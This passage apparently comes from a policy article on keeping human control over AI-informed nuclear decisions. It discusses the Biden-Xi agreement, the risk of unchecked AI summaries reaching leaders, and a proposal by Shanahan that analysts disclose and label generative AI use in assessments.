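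The agreement between Biden and Xi covers the decision to launch but not the advice behind it. If a president ordered a launch because an AI wrongly reported incoming missiles, a human would still have made the decision. The working paper also covers the information that leaders receive, but "human control and involvement" could mean only that an officer forwarded an AI's summary without checking it. The airmen killed by Patriot missiles in 2003 died even though the crews were involved in the decision to fire.

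Shanahan proposes that American leaders require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would require few resources but would be hard to do completely, because a chatbot's summary could reach nuclear planners inside an ordinary intelligence report. He wants the armed forces to trace the routes by which this could happen in advance, since there may be no time to ask during a crisis. If nearly every report involves some AI, a president will learn almost nothing from a label that reads only "AI used". Analysts could make the label more useful by identifying the claims that came from the AI and stating whether anyone had confirmed them from another source.
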